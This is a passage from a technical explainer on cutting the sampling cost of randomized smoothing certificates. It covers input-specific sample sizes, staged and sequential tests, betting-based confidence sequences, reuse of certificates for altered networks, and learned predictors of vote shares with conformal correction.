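| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 49% | 76% | 97% |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 40% | 66% | 94% |
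| 0.99999 | 4.26σ | 35% | 58% | 88% |
| Law, for all inputs | | 49% | 84% | 98% |

The law is accurate for p_A between about 0.9 and 0.99. Above 0.999, votes are usually unanimous at small n, so the radius cap determines the certified radius. With 1,000 votes, an input with p_A = 0.99999 loses 42% of its radius rather than the predicted 16%.

Inputs of this kind are common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, used up to 500,000 votes per image on an ImageNet network at σ = 0.5 and certified 29.8% of the test images at radius 2.0. That radius is beyond the cap for 100,000 votes and requires p_A above 0.99996. For a well-trained network, the 2024 law is therefore least accurate on the images the network handles best, which probably explains why the ImageNet losses exceeded the prediction.

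The vision-language results are consistent with both the law and the caps. If every vote had been unanimous, the caps alone would have made the radius at 100 samples 61% of the radius at 1,000 samples and 47% of the radius at 10,000. The law gives nearly the same ratios, and so does the experiment. The two explanations give clearly different predictions only with more samples. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the radius by 17% according to the law, but by 55% for an input whose votes stay unanimous.

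This also limits one use that Seferis, Kollias and Cheng propose, certifying with 100 samples and extrapolating to the radius a larger run would give. After 100 unanimous votes, p_A could be 0.97 or 0.99999.

### Giving each input its own sample size

Some inputs need many more votes than others to get close to the full radius. Suppose σ = 1 and the developer accepts a radius 0.05 below what 100,000 votes would certify. An input with p_A = 0.9 then needs about 6,300 votes, one with p_A = 0.99 about 18,000, and one with unanimous votes about 82,000. Drawing the same number for every input therefore gives some inputs more votes than they need or others too few.

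Chen and colleagues call their remedy input-specific sampling. The developer sets a full sample size, for example 100,000, and a limit on the radius lost. The procedure is:

1. Before seeing any input, take a grid of values for p_A. For each, compute the radius that the full sample would certify, subtract the allowed loss, and find the smallest sample that still reaches the result. Store these sample sizes as a map.
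2. For each input, draw a pilot batch of 1% of the full sample size and compute a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for p_A.
3. Look up the sample size at both ends of the interval and take the larger.
4. Draw the remaining votes and compute the certificate as usual.

The map depends on σ, α, the full sample size and the allowed loss, but not on the network or the data. Computing it took less than a second when the allowed loss was an absolute distance.

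Chen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 trained by consistency regularisation, which trains the network to give similar outputs on differently noised copies of an image. At σ = 1, certification on one RTX 2080 Ti took 962 minutes with 100,000 votes per image and 250 minutes with a loss limit of 0.05. The table compares the method with giving every image the same reduced number of votes. The last five columns are certified accuracies.

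| Method | Average votes | Minutes | ACR | r = 0 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-specific, limit 0.05 | 25,987 | 250 | 0.958 | 40.6% | 31.8% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Same size for all | 26,000 | 250 | 0.917 | 41.0% | 32.6% | 24.0% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Input-specific, limit 0.10 | 19,209 | 185 | 0.943 | 40.2% | 31.8% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 13.4% |

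Using 104,200 votes for every input gave an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.976. Compared with that, input-specific sampling reduced compute by about three quarters and the average radius by roughly 2%. On CIFAR-10 it saved more, using about a fifth of the votes for the same limit.

Compared with uniform sampling using the same total number of votes, input-specific sampling gains almost entirely at the largest radii. With 26,000 votes per input, uniform sampling cannot certify a radius above 3.46σ, so its certified accuracy is zero at a radius of 3.5. Input-specific sampling is slightly worse at small radii because it gives few votes to inputs with a low p_A, and none if the full sample would certify a radius below 0.05. This trade raises ACR, but a user interested in small perturbations would prefer uniform sampling. Limiting the reduction to a percentage of each radius, such as 5%,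 treats uncertain inputs better but saves fewer votes when the limit is strict. On ImageNet, a 1% limit still needed about 70% of the votes.

*RRISE* describes input-specific budgets as spending fewer samples on easy inputs and more on ambiguous ones, and credits the idea to the 2024 scaling law. But Chen and colleagues proposed input-specific budgets in 2022, and under an absolute limit on the loss of radius, their method gives the easiest inputs the most samples.

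### Is the loss really limited?

Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the loss of radius stays within the limit. But their definition of the loss assumes that the vote share equals p_A exactly in both the reduced and the full sample, so Voráček calls their method of controlling the loss heuristic.

The loss in a given run can exceed the limit even when the expected loss does not. For an input with p_A = 0.9 at σ = 1, a typical pilot batch leads to a sample size of about 7,300 votes. The expected loss is then 0.045, within the limit of 0.05, but the radius from 7,300 votes has a standard deviation of about 0.02. In roughly 40% of cases, a separate run with 100,000 votes would certify a radius more than 0.05 larger. Chen and colleagues report a largest loss of exactly 0.05 over their test images, which suggests that they computed it with fixed vote shares.

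The printed algorithm pools the pilot votes with the later ones and applies Clopper–Pearson as if the total had been fixed in advance. But the pilot votes determined that total, so the binomial proof of the certificate no longer applies, although the effect is probably small. Using the pilot batch only to pick the class and the sample size, and computing the bound from fresh votes, restores the proof. This takes 1,000 more votes per image, about 4% of the ImageNet average.

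Voráček points to two ways to make the limit on the loss rigorous. One is an adaptive estimation algorithm that Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross published in 1995. The other is confidence sequences, which give an interval for p_A after every vote, with a probability of 1 − α that all the intervals are correct. One can then keep sampling until the interval is short enough, and its upper end bounds how much higher p_A could be. Voráček tried this on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1. Reaching an interval width of 0.03 took about 21,000 votes on average, 0.02 took 47,000 to 49,000, and 0.01 took almost 200,000.

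These widths are in units of probability, and the radius they represent depends on where the interval lies. At σ = 1, a width of 0.02 corresponds to a radius of 0.05 just above p_A = 0.5, 0.11 just below 0.9, and 0.45 just below 0.99. Measuring the width in radius instead fails when the votes are unanimous. The upper end of the interval is then always 1, which puts no finite upper limit on the radius, so no finite number of samples is enough to prove that such an input has lost only 0.05 of its true radius.

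The loss in radius can still be provably limited relative to a standard run of 100,000 votes. The radius certified by that run cannot exceed the cap of 3.81σ, and it exceeds the true radius with probability at most α. Sampling can therefore stop once the certified radius is within 0.05 of the smaller of the cap and the radius at the upper end of the confidence interval. The loss then exceeds 0.05 with probability at most 2α. Inputs with unanimous votes would still need more than 82,000 votes, so any saving would have to come from other inputs.

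## Stopping as soon as the question is settled

Often a developer needs to know only whether an input is certifiable at one radius r, fixed in advance. Voráček calls this by far the most common setting in the robustness literature. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) exceeds r exactly when p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), so the task is to decide from samples whether an unknown probability is above a known threshold. At σ = 1 the threshold is 0.691 for a radius of 0.5, 0.894 for 1.25 and 0.977 for 2.

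Most inputs need far fewer than 100,000 votes to settle whether they can be certified at a given radius. With α = 0.001 and σ = 1, 19 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.5, 62 certify 1.25, and 301 certify 2. An input with p_A = 0.5 can be rejected just as easily. The difficulty is stopping early without losing the guarantee.

### Why checking an ordinary interval repeatedly fails

The Clopper–Pearson bound may fail with probability α each time someone computes it. Suppose a developer recomputes it after every vote and certifies the first time it passes the threshold. Take r = σ, so the threshold is 0.841, and an input whose p_A lies just below it, so that any certificate is false. With α = 0.001, the first three chances to certify come:

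- after 40 votes, if all agree (0.10% of runs);
- after 54 votes with one dissent, if the dissent came in the first 40 (another 0.07%);
- after 67 votes with two dissents, if neither earlier chance succeeded (another 0.04%).

The failure probability is already 0.21% after 67 votes, more than twice the stated level, and it keeps growing with more votes. A standard random-walk approximation gives roughly 3% by 100,000 votes. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which deals with online experiments, the probability rises to 100% if the sample may grow without limit.

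Checking results even a few times can also raise the false positive rate. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias at the 5% level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests gave a false positive in 16.5% of 10,000 runs. A test of the betting type described below, which is designed for continuous checking, gave one in 3.1%.

A developer can repeatedly check an upper bound and give up when it falls below the threshold. This can't produce a false certificate, though it may mean abstaining on a certifiable input.

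### Certifying in stages

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, allow a small number of looks and pay for each one. Their procedure, CERTIFYADP, usually has four stages:

1. Pick a candidate class from the selection samples, as in CERTIFY.
2. Draw 100 fresh noisy copies and compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability with failure probability α/4. If it reaches Φ(r/σ), certify radius r and stop.
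3. Otherwise compute an upper bound from the same votes with failure probability β/3. If it is below Φ(r/σ), abstain and stop.
4. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000.
5. If the last stage doesn't certify the input, abstain.

The probability that any of the four lower bounds fails is at most α. The second error rate, β, limits the chance of wrongly giving up in the first three stages. At r = σ with α = β = 0.001, the first stage certifies the input if at least 96 of the 100 votes go to the candidate, gives up if at most 70 do, and otherwise passes the input to the next stage.

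The last stage has 120,000 votes because it is tested at α/4, a stricter level than α. For a unanimous vote to match the radius CERTIFY certifies with n votes, the last stage needs n × ln(4/α)/ln(1/α) votes, which is about 1.2n at α = 0.001. This many votes match the radius cap but fall slightly short for smaller radii, where the votes are split and matching CERTIFY takes about 1.27n.

The guarantee also holds if each stage reuses the votes from earlier stages. The total number of votes at each stage is still fixed in advance, and the failure probabilities can be added even when the stages aren't independent. Reusing votes this way, the last stage could reach 120,000 votes by drawing only 108,900 new ones.

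Horváth and colleagues tested the stages on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.001 and a network trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25. The average vote counts in the table follow from the shares in the rows above them, plus 100 selection samples.

| | r = 0.25 (σ) | r = 0.75 (3σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled with 100 votes | 75.4% | 48.8% |
| Settled with 1,000 votes | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| Settled with 10,000 votes | 5.6% | 29.4% |
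| Reached the last stage | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Average votes per input | 4,900 | 16,900 |
| Reduction compared with CERTIFY | 20-fold | 6-fold |

At r = 0.25, only 3% of the inputs reached the last stage, but they used about 80% of the votes. At r = 0.75, certifying an input at level α/4 takes more than 6,100 unanimous votes, so the first two stages can only end in abstention. Using fewer stages saved less. At r = 0.25, the reduction was 10-fold with two stages and 17-fold with three. Certified accuracy was 60.0% in all three cases.

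The largest reduction was 55-fold, for an ensemble of ten networks at r = 0.25. Averaging the networks' outputs makes the votes more consistent, so more inputs can be settled with few samples. Separately, the paper also reduces the compute needed for each ensemble vote. In the worst case, an input goes through all four stages and takes 131,200 forward passes, compared with 100,100 for CERTIFY.

### Confidence sequences and the union bound

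A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together with probability 1 − α, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance how many times to check the data. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this property is equivalent to having a valid interval whenever the user stops, for whatever reason. The idea goes back to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

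Stopping as soon as the question is settled requires a wider interval. Howard and colleagues found that one of their constructions stayed within twice the width of an ordinary fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

Voráček builds two confidence sequences for votes. The first uses the union bound, which adds up failure probabilities as in the Bonferroni correction. It computes a randomized Clopper–Pearson interval each time the number of votes doubles. The interval after 2ᵏ votes has an allowed failure probability of α/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), these probabilities sum to exactly α over all k ≥ 1, even if sampling never ends.

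Checking only at doublings keeps the intervals narrow. If the procedure checked after every vote, its allowance would have to shrink faster than α/t for the sum to stay finite. The logarithm of the allowance, which determines the width, would then grow like ln t. With doublings, only log₂ t checks have taken place by vote t, and the width is of order

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t) / t).

The double logarithm grows very slowly. For 100,000 votes, ln t is 11.5 and ln ln t is 2.4. Between checks, the procedure keeps the last interval, which was computed from at least half of the current votes. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a running average deviates from its mean over an infinite sequence, and it implies that no confidence sequence can narrow at a faster rate.

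The error probability allowed at a check is α/110 after 1,024 votes and α/306 after 131,072 votes. At α = 0.001, a fixed sample needs a margin of 3.1 standard deviations, while these two checks need about 4.3 and 4.5. For a unanimous input at r = σ, the procedure certifies after 64 votes, while a single planned batch would need 40.

Doubling is simple to analyse, but an input has to wait for the next check before it can stop. In his experiments Voráček let the sample grow by only 10% between checks and gave check number k the allowance 5α/((k+4)(k+5)), which also adds up to α over all checks. His results were not sensitive to these choices. Checking more often and using up α more slowly help when t is large but hurt when it is small. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) likewise finds no schedule that is best everywhere. For example, if the allowance halves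 at every check, the later intervals have almost 100% confidence and are needlessly wide.

### Betting against the threshold

Voráček's second confidence sequence comes from a betting game. The game assumes that each vote goes to the candidate class with a chosen probability p. A player starts with 1 unit of money and bets all their money before each vote, a fraction q on the candidate class and 1 − q against it. The winning bet pays 1/p times its stake if the vote goes to the candidate class and 1/(1 − p) times its stake otherwise. A candidate vote therefore multiplies the player's wealth by q/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

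If p is the true probability, the expected multiplier is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

whatever q the player chooses. The game is fair, and the wealth is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Ville's inequality says that a nonnegative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The reason is that a player in a fair game can't raise the average outcome by choosing when to stop. If wealth reached 1,000 in more than one run out of 1,000, a player who always stopped there would finish with more than 1 on average.

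So if the player's wealth reaches 1,000, the procedure can reject p at α = 0.001, no matter how often anyone looked.

The player makes money when p is wrong and the stakes follow the true probability. The stake that maximises the average growth of log wealth is q = p_A, a rule called the Kelly criterion. Since p_A is unknown, the player estimates it from past votes. Using the plain vote share would be fatal, because after one "cat" the share is 1, the player stakes everything on "cat", and the first "fox" ends the game. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate avoids this by adding half a vote to each side:

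q = (H + ½) / (t + 1), after H candidate votes out of t.

The table follows six votes at σ = 1 and r = 0.5, where the player bets against p = 0.691.

| Vote | Stake on "cat" | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cat | 0.500 | 0.723 | 0.72 |
| 2: cat | 0.750 | 1.085 | 0.78 |
| 3: cat | 0.833 | 1.205 | 0.95 |
| 4: fox | 0.875 | 0.405 | 0.38 |
| 5: cat | 0.700 | 1.012 | 0.39 |
| 6: cat | 0.750 | 1.085 | 0.42 |

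The first bets lose money even on correct guesses, because the player starts with no information. If every vote is "cat", wealth passes 1,000 at vote 25, and a single vote for another class anywhere among the first 25 delays this to vote 35. With unanimous votes, certifying a radius of 1.25 takes 88 votes and a radius of 2 takes 459. Batches of a size fixed in advance would need 19, 62 and 301 votes for the three radii, so being able to stop at any time takes about a third to a half more votes on an easy input.

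To get an interval, the procedure plays the game against every p between 0 and 1 at once. This is possible because the stakes don't depend on p. Wealth against p after H candidate votes out of t is

(product of the stakes on the actual outcomes) / (pᴴ (1 − p)ᵗ⁻ᴴ).

The player's wealth from betting against p is smallest when p equals the vote share H/t and increases in both directions, so the values of p not yet rejected form an interval, and binary search finds its ends. If the threshold Φ(r/σ) has been rejected and the vote share is above it, every smaller p is rejected too, so the input is certified at radius r.

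Wealth depends only on H and t, not on the order of the votes. A developer can therefore compute in advance how many candidate votes are enough to stop at each t, and look the number up during sampling.

In theory the betting sequence is slightly worse than the union bound, because its width contains ln t instead of ln ln t, but it needed fewer votes in most of Voráček's tests.

### Wald's test as the ideal

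*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the sequential probability ratio test, which decides between two specific probabilities, p₀ and a larger p₁. After each vote, the test multiplies a running ratio by p₁/p₀ if the vote is for the candidate and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) otherwise. It chooses p₁ when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and p₀ when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α and β are the approximate chances of wrongly choosing p₁ and p₀, respectively. With both set to 0.001, the limits are 999 and 1/999.

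The ratio equals the wealth of a player who always bets against p₀ as if the true probability were p₁. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, whether the true probability is p₀ or p₁.

Voráček uses it as a benchmark by letting it know both the threshold p₀ and the true p_A. No real procedure has this knowledge. The benchmark needs about ln(1/α)/D votes, where

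D = p_A ln(p_A/p₀) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − p₀))

is the average growth of log wealth per vote. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies the same formula to software agents. To tell a reliability of 95% from one of 85% at α = 0.05, it gives about 58 sessions for Wald's test and 184 for a fixed sample based on Hoeffding's inequality. Much of that gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A fixed-sample binomial test with 5% errors in both directions would need around 90 sessions.

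The next table gives approximate average votes at σ = 1, r = 0.5 and α = β = 0.001. The betting figures come from an approximation to the wealth formula.

| True p_A | Certifiable at 0.5? | Wald's test with p_A known | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 22 | 28 |
| 0.90 | yes | 56 | 70 |
| 0.75 | yes | 830 | 1,200 |
| 0.70 | yes | 40,000 | 72,000 |
| 0.60 | no | 370 | 520 |
| 0.50 | no | 87 | 113 |

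### Savings on CIFAR-10

Voráček ran the staged method and both confidence sequences on CIFAR-10 with a network trained at σ = 1, then retrained the network and repeated the experiment. The table gives the average number of votes needed to settle the question for one image.

| Network | Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| | Union bound | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
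| | Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | Stages | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| | Union bound | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| | Betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

All three methods use less than 5% of the usual 100,000 votes. Moving from stages to betting cuts the number of votes by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7 for the first network and 1.2 to 1.9 for the retrained one, much less than moving from CERTIFY to stages does. The paper's main text gives only the first network's figures, so its comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the confidence sequences.

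Voráček criticizes the staged method for its large jumps in sample size and its even split of α. If an input narrowly fails to settle after 1,000 votes, the method has to draw 10,000 more. Adding stages would make the jumps smaller, but each stage would get a smaller share of α, which does the most harm when there are few votes. He also calls the method a heuristic, but that can apply only to its efficiency, because Horváth and colleagues prove that its certificates are valid.

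Betting reduced computing time less than it reduced the number of votes. At r = 0.5, the first network took 0.13 seconds per image with stages and 0.05 seconds with betting, a 2.6-fold reduction, compared with 3.7-fold for votes. Deciding after each vote conflicts with the large batches that a GPU needs. Voráček filled each batch of 100 with noisy copies of several images, prioritizing undecided images with the fewest votes. This works for a test set, but a service certifying a single query may as well draw 100 copies at once, since drawing 25 one after another would take longer.

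The samples used to select the candidate class also become a noticeable share of the total. If 28 votes settle an input, a separate selection batch of 100 samples is larger than the test itself. A smaller selection batch would reduce the total without weakening the guarantee.

### Which inputs stay expensive

Inputs with p_A close to the threshold dominate the bill. Near the threshold, the ideal number of votes is about

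2p₀(1 − p₀) ln(1/α) / (p_A − p₀)²,

so halving the gap quadruples the votes. In the earlier table, p_A = 0.70 is only 0.009 above the threshold, which corresponds to a true radius of 0.524 against a target of 0.5.

A few such images can determine the average for a whole test set. In a set of 500, one image that takes 100,000 votes adds 200 to the average. This probably explains why retraining the same network raised the average for betting at r = 0.5 from 531 to 2,206 votes, since retraining slightly changes which images lie near the threshold.

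If p_A equals the threshold exactly, a confidence sequence almost never settles the question, so any practical implementation needs a maximum number of votes. This limit doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the intervals are valid whenever sampling stops and the procedure can report the input as undecided. Sampling can also resume later on an undecided input. CERTIFY doesn't allow this, because its single bound uses up all of α.

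Another way to limit the number of samples is to treat some errors as unimportant. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), a survey of methods for checking whether a system meets a requirement with a given probability, describes an indifference region around the threshold, within which either answer is acceptable. A narrower region requires more samples. For smoothing, a developer might accept either answer when p_A is between 0.691 and 0.70, and run Wald's test with these two values as p₀ and p₁.

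Wald's test then takes about 40,000 votes on average if p_A is one of the two values, but about 138,000 if it lies halfway between them. A fixed sample with the same two error rates would need about 111,000. The optimality theorem covers only the two chosen values, so the test can take more votes than a fixed sample on the hardest inputs, where p_A lies between those values.

### The second error rate

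A sampling procedure for this task has three linked quantities: the chance α of certifying an input that isn't certifiable at r, the chance β of refusing one that is, and the number of votes. CERTIFY fixes α and the number of votes, which together determine β for a given input. In clear cases, β is far smaller than it needs to be. In Voráček's example, with a probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, 1,000 votes already reduce the chance of a wrong refusal to about 2 in a billion, so another 99,000 votes add nothing useful. Close to the threshold, β is large. At σ = 1 and r = 0.5, CERTIFY refuses a certifiable input with p_A = 0.692 in more than 99% of runs.

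A sequential method fixes the error rates α and β and lets the number of votes vary. Voráček's definition of the task treats both errors alike, but a false certificate misleads someone about safety, while a wrong refusal only makes the classifier look less robust than it is. Wrong refusals lower certified accuracy by at most β on average over a test set, or one percentage point when β = 0.01.

The number of votes needed to refuse an input is proportional to ln(1/β), so raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts it by a third. For p_A = 0.60 in the earlier table, the ideal test would refuse after about 250 votes instead of 370. Certifying the good inputs takes as many votes as before.

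In the staged method, β limits the rate of wrong refusals only in the first three stages. The method also refuses an input that reaches the last stage and narrowly misses the bound, but nothing limits how often this refusal is wrong.

### One radius at a time

A run that stops as soon as it settles radius r gives almost no information about larger radii. An input with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 1 has a true radius of 2.33, but a betting run at r = 0.5 ends after about 28 votes with a lower bound barely above 0.691, which certifies a radius barely above 0.5. The results can't be used to plot certified accuracy beyond r or to compute an average certified radius. For this reason, Voráček says that comparing robustness curves is meaningless in the sequential task.

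Many papers report certified accuracy at six or more radii. The staged method uses its whole α on one radius, so a developer has to run it separately for each, and the vote counts add up. A confidence sequence can settle every radius in one run because its intervals hold for all thresholds simultaneously. After settling r = 0.5, the developer keeps the votes and draws more as needed to settle r = 1.25 and then r = 2. The total is the number of votes needed for the hardest radius.

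For a full curve up to the radius cap, early stopping saves no samples on inputs whose votes stay unanimous, because they need the whole sample to reach the cap.

### Recent sequential methods

*RRISE* describes confidence sequences as a way to stop sampling once the estimated radius is stable enough. This rule is looser than the one Voráček tested, but it is safe with a confidence sequence, though not with an ordinary interval. *RRISE* and most other smoothing papers from 2026 still draw fixed batches.

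*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends confidence sequences to smoothed classifiers that average scores instead of counting votes. It estimates the mean difference, over noisy copies, between the candidate class's score and the highest score of any other class. This is conservative because the average of the highest rival score is at least as large as the highest average rival score. The interval is centred on a weighted average of the observed differences, where each weight λ depends only on earlier observations, and it adapts to the spread of the differences.

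Betting methods have spread faster in other areas of testing:

- *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) uses the wealth process to certify how a system developed in simulation performs in reality. Its measurements aren't limited to 0 and 1, so the Kelly stake depends on their variance as well as their mean, and the method keeps each stake within limits so that wealth stays positive.
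- *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a language model's average error on a fixed pool of test questions. A cheaper model predicts the error on every question, and the method spends its evaluations where they most reduce the remaining uncertainty, so that the interval reaches the required width sooner.

An earlier related paper, *PRoA* (2022), uses a sequential form of Hoeffding's inequality to test whether a network's label stays the same on at least a given share of randomly transformed inputs. This property is weaker than a certified radius because it allows some transformations to change the label.

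The statistical theory now has a textbook, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), which treats wealth in a betting game as a general measure of evidence and connects the misuse of repeated looks at the data to the wider failure of scientific results to replicate. To apply the theory to votes, a developer needs only the Krichevsky–Trofimov stakes, a wealth limit of 1/α and a maximum number of votes.

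## Avoiding fresh sampling: reused certificates, learned predictors and formulas

Stopping early reduces the number of noisy copies per certificate, but every new input or model still needs new copies. A developer can avoid most of this sampling by reusing votes from an earlier certificate, training a network to predict the vote shares, deriving the shares from a formula, or choosing noise with so few possible values that a computer can enumerate them all. Reuse and enumeration keep a guarantee for each input, but the published predictors and formulas do not.

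### Certifying a slightly changed model

Developers often alter a network after training to make it smaller or faster. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning removes the weights that matter least. Each altered network is a new base classifier, so the old certificates no longer apply. A developer comparing ten variants would have to certify the test set ten times.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the old certificates instead. Suppose an earlier run showed that the original network f returns "cat" with probability at least p_low. The variant also returns "cat" on every noisy copy where f returns "cat" and the two networks agree. If they disagree with probability at most ζ, the variant therefore returns "cat" with probability at least p_low − ζ. For each input, the procedure is:

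1. While certifying f, store the candidate class, p_low, the random seeds of the noise, and the label that f gave each noisy copy.
2. Regenerate some of the same noisy copies from the seeds and run only the variant on them.
3. Count the copies on which the two labels differ, and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound ζ on the probability of a difference, with failure probability α_ζ.
4. If p_low − ζ is above 1/2, return the stored class with radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low − ζ).

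Using fresh noise would require running both networks and double the computation. The stored data took less than 2 megabytes in the largest experiment.

Bounding the probability of a rare event takes fewer samples than bounding one near 0.5 because the event's count varies less. The number of samples needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event with probability 0.5 and 0.0475 for one with probability 0.05. For a target error of 0.5% at 99% confidence, Ugare and colleagues calculate that these events need 216,900 and 41,500 samples. The difference is greater for even rarer events. If two networks agree on all of 1,000 copies, the upper bound on disagreement is 0.007 at α_ζ = 0.001, whereas an ordinary lower bound from 1,000 votes split almost evenly is about 0.05 below the vote share.

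Common alterations to a network cause few disagreements. With 1,000 noisy copies per input at σ = 1, the average ζ after quantization to 8-bit integers was 0.009 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for an ImageNet network. After pruning 10% of the weights, it was 0.010 and 0.008, respectively. Much of each value is probably an allowance for sampling error, since even zero disagreements in 1,000 copies give ζ = 0.0046 at 99% confidence.

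The next table shows the effect for an input with p_A = 0.8, which the developer originally certified with 100,000 votes. It assumes that the networks disagree on 0.2% of copies and that α and α_ζ are both 0.001. Fresh certification uses the same total failure probability, 0.002.

| Copies run on the variant | Radius with reuse | Radius with fresh votes | Fresh votes needed to match reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
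| 1,000 | 0.79σ | 0.71σ | about 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.81σ | 0.80σ | about 23,000 |

The advantage disappears when p_A is close to 1, because votes for any other class are then also rare. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies gives a lower bound of 0.9931, and subtracting ζ = 0.0069 from the old bound can't give a higher one. The procedure therefore switches to fresh votes when p_low is above a threshold near 1.

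Ugare and colleagues report that incremental smoothing was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying the variant from scratch. The guarantee holds for each input with probability at least 1 − (α + α_ζ). The two bounds don't have to be independent, so both can use the same noise.

The developer must fix the variant before looking at the stored labels, because adjusting it until it agrees with f on those particular copies would make ζ too small. A false p_low can also cause failures in many variants at once, because every variant's certificate for that input reuses it.

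The procedure counts every disagreement between f and the variant, including copies on which f was wrong and the variant returns "cat". Only copies on which f returns "cat" and the variant does not can lower the probability of "cat", so counting just those would tighten the bound. This count is still valid and never gives a larger ζ.

### Skipping networks in an ensemble

Horváth and colleagues use staged sampling to reduce the number of votes and consensus voting to reduce the work per vote in ensembles. An ensemble of ten networks normally runs all ten on every noisy copy and averages their outputs. With consensus voting, the networks run in a fixed order. If the first few agree on a class, that class is the vote; otherwise, the remaining networks run too.

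For example, if the first two of ten networks agree on 90% of noisy copies, each copy takes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 network runs on average instead of ten. The saving is largest for inputs that are easy to classify under noise.

The certificate remains valid because the rule for combining the networks assigns one class to each noisy image, so the combination is itself a base classifier. It differs slightly from the full ensemble, since the first two networks can agree on a class that the other eight would have outvoted. The service must therefore use the same rule for prediction as for certification.

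### Predicting the vote shares

Consensus voting still needs thousands of noisy copies of the image. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) replaces most of them with one run of a surrogate network, which takes the clean image and predicts the share of votes each class would receive.

The surrogate's training data came from running noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 100,000 noisy copies of each training image. This took 180 to 190 hours, while training the surrogate took 15 to 70 minutes, depending on its size. To certify a new image, the method first runs PREDICT with 100 noisy copies. If the surrogate's top class matches the result, the method multiplies the surrogate's predicted vote shares by 100,000 and puts the product into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a count of real votes.

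The size of the reported speed-up is unclear. The abstract gives nearly 600 times, while the main text gives a time reduction of approximately 600%, which is impossible if taken literally. Ordinary certification took 11.5 seconds per image with 100,000 votes, so a 600-fold speed-up would mean about 0.02 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* later measured 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the surrogate method and 9.8 for standard smoothing, a factor of about 25. On ImageNet the factor was 20.

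The label has the usual guarantee because it comes from PREDICT, but the radius has none. Clopper–Pearson accounts for the randomness of 100,000 independent votes, but the surrogate predicts the share without drawing them. If it predicts 0.99 when the true p_A is 0.90, the formula lowers 0.99 only to 0.989. At σ = 0.5, the method then certifies a radius of 1.145, while the largest radius that p_A supports is 0.641. Raising the 100,000 in the formula to a million would increase the radius without adding evidence.

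Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate can overestimate or underestimate the radius. They find that the average certified radius is 5–10% lower than with real sampling, but an average can be too low even if many individual radii are too high. Results from another paper, *RRISE*, suggest that large overestimates are common. *RRISE* retrained such a surrogate for CIFAR-10, and the surrogate's predicted share exceeded a lower bound from real votes by at least 0.28 on about a quarter of the images checked. An error of that size could turn a true share of 0.70 into 0.98 and, at the σ = 0.25 used there, a radius of 0.13 into one of 0.51. Starting the training from the base classifier's weights reduced the 0.28 to 0.03 on CIFAR-10, but the corresponding figure on CIFAR-100 was still 0.42.

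### Correcting the prediction

RRISE also predicts the shares in one pass, but it subtracts a correction before computing the radius. Its surrogate is a copy of the base classifier with only the last layer retrained. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is linear in the measured vote shares, so the random errors in those shares average out. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which does not have this property.

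The correction comes from conformal prediction, a general way to turn past errors into a bound on the next one. It works as follows:

1. Set aside M inputs that played no part in training.
2. For each, record the surrogate's top class and predicted share q.
3. Draw real noisy copies of that input, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of the same class, with failure probability β.
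4. Subtract the bound from q. The result is the amount by which the surrogate may have overestimated.
5. Sort these M differences, and take the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, as the correction d. If it is negative, use zero.
6. For every new input, use q − d as the lower bound on p_A. If it is above 1/2, return the surrogate's class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − d).

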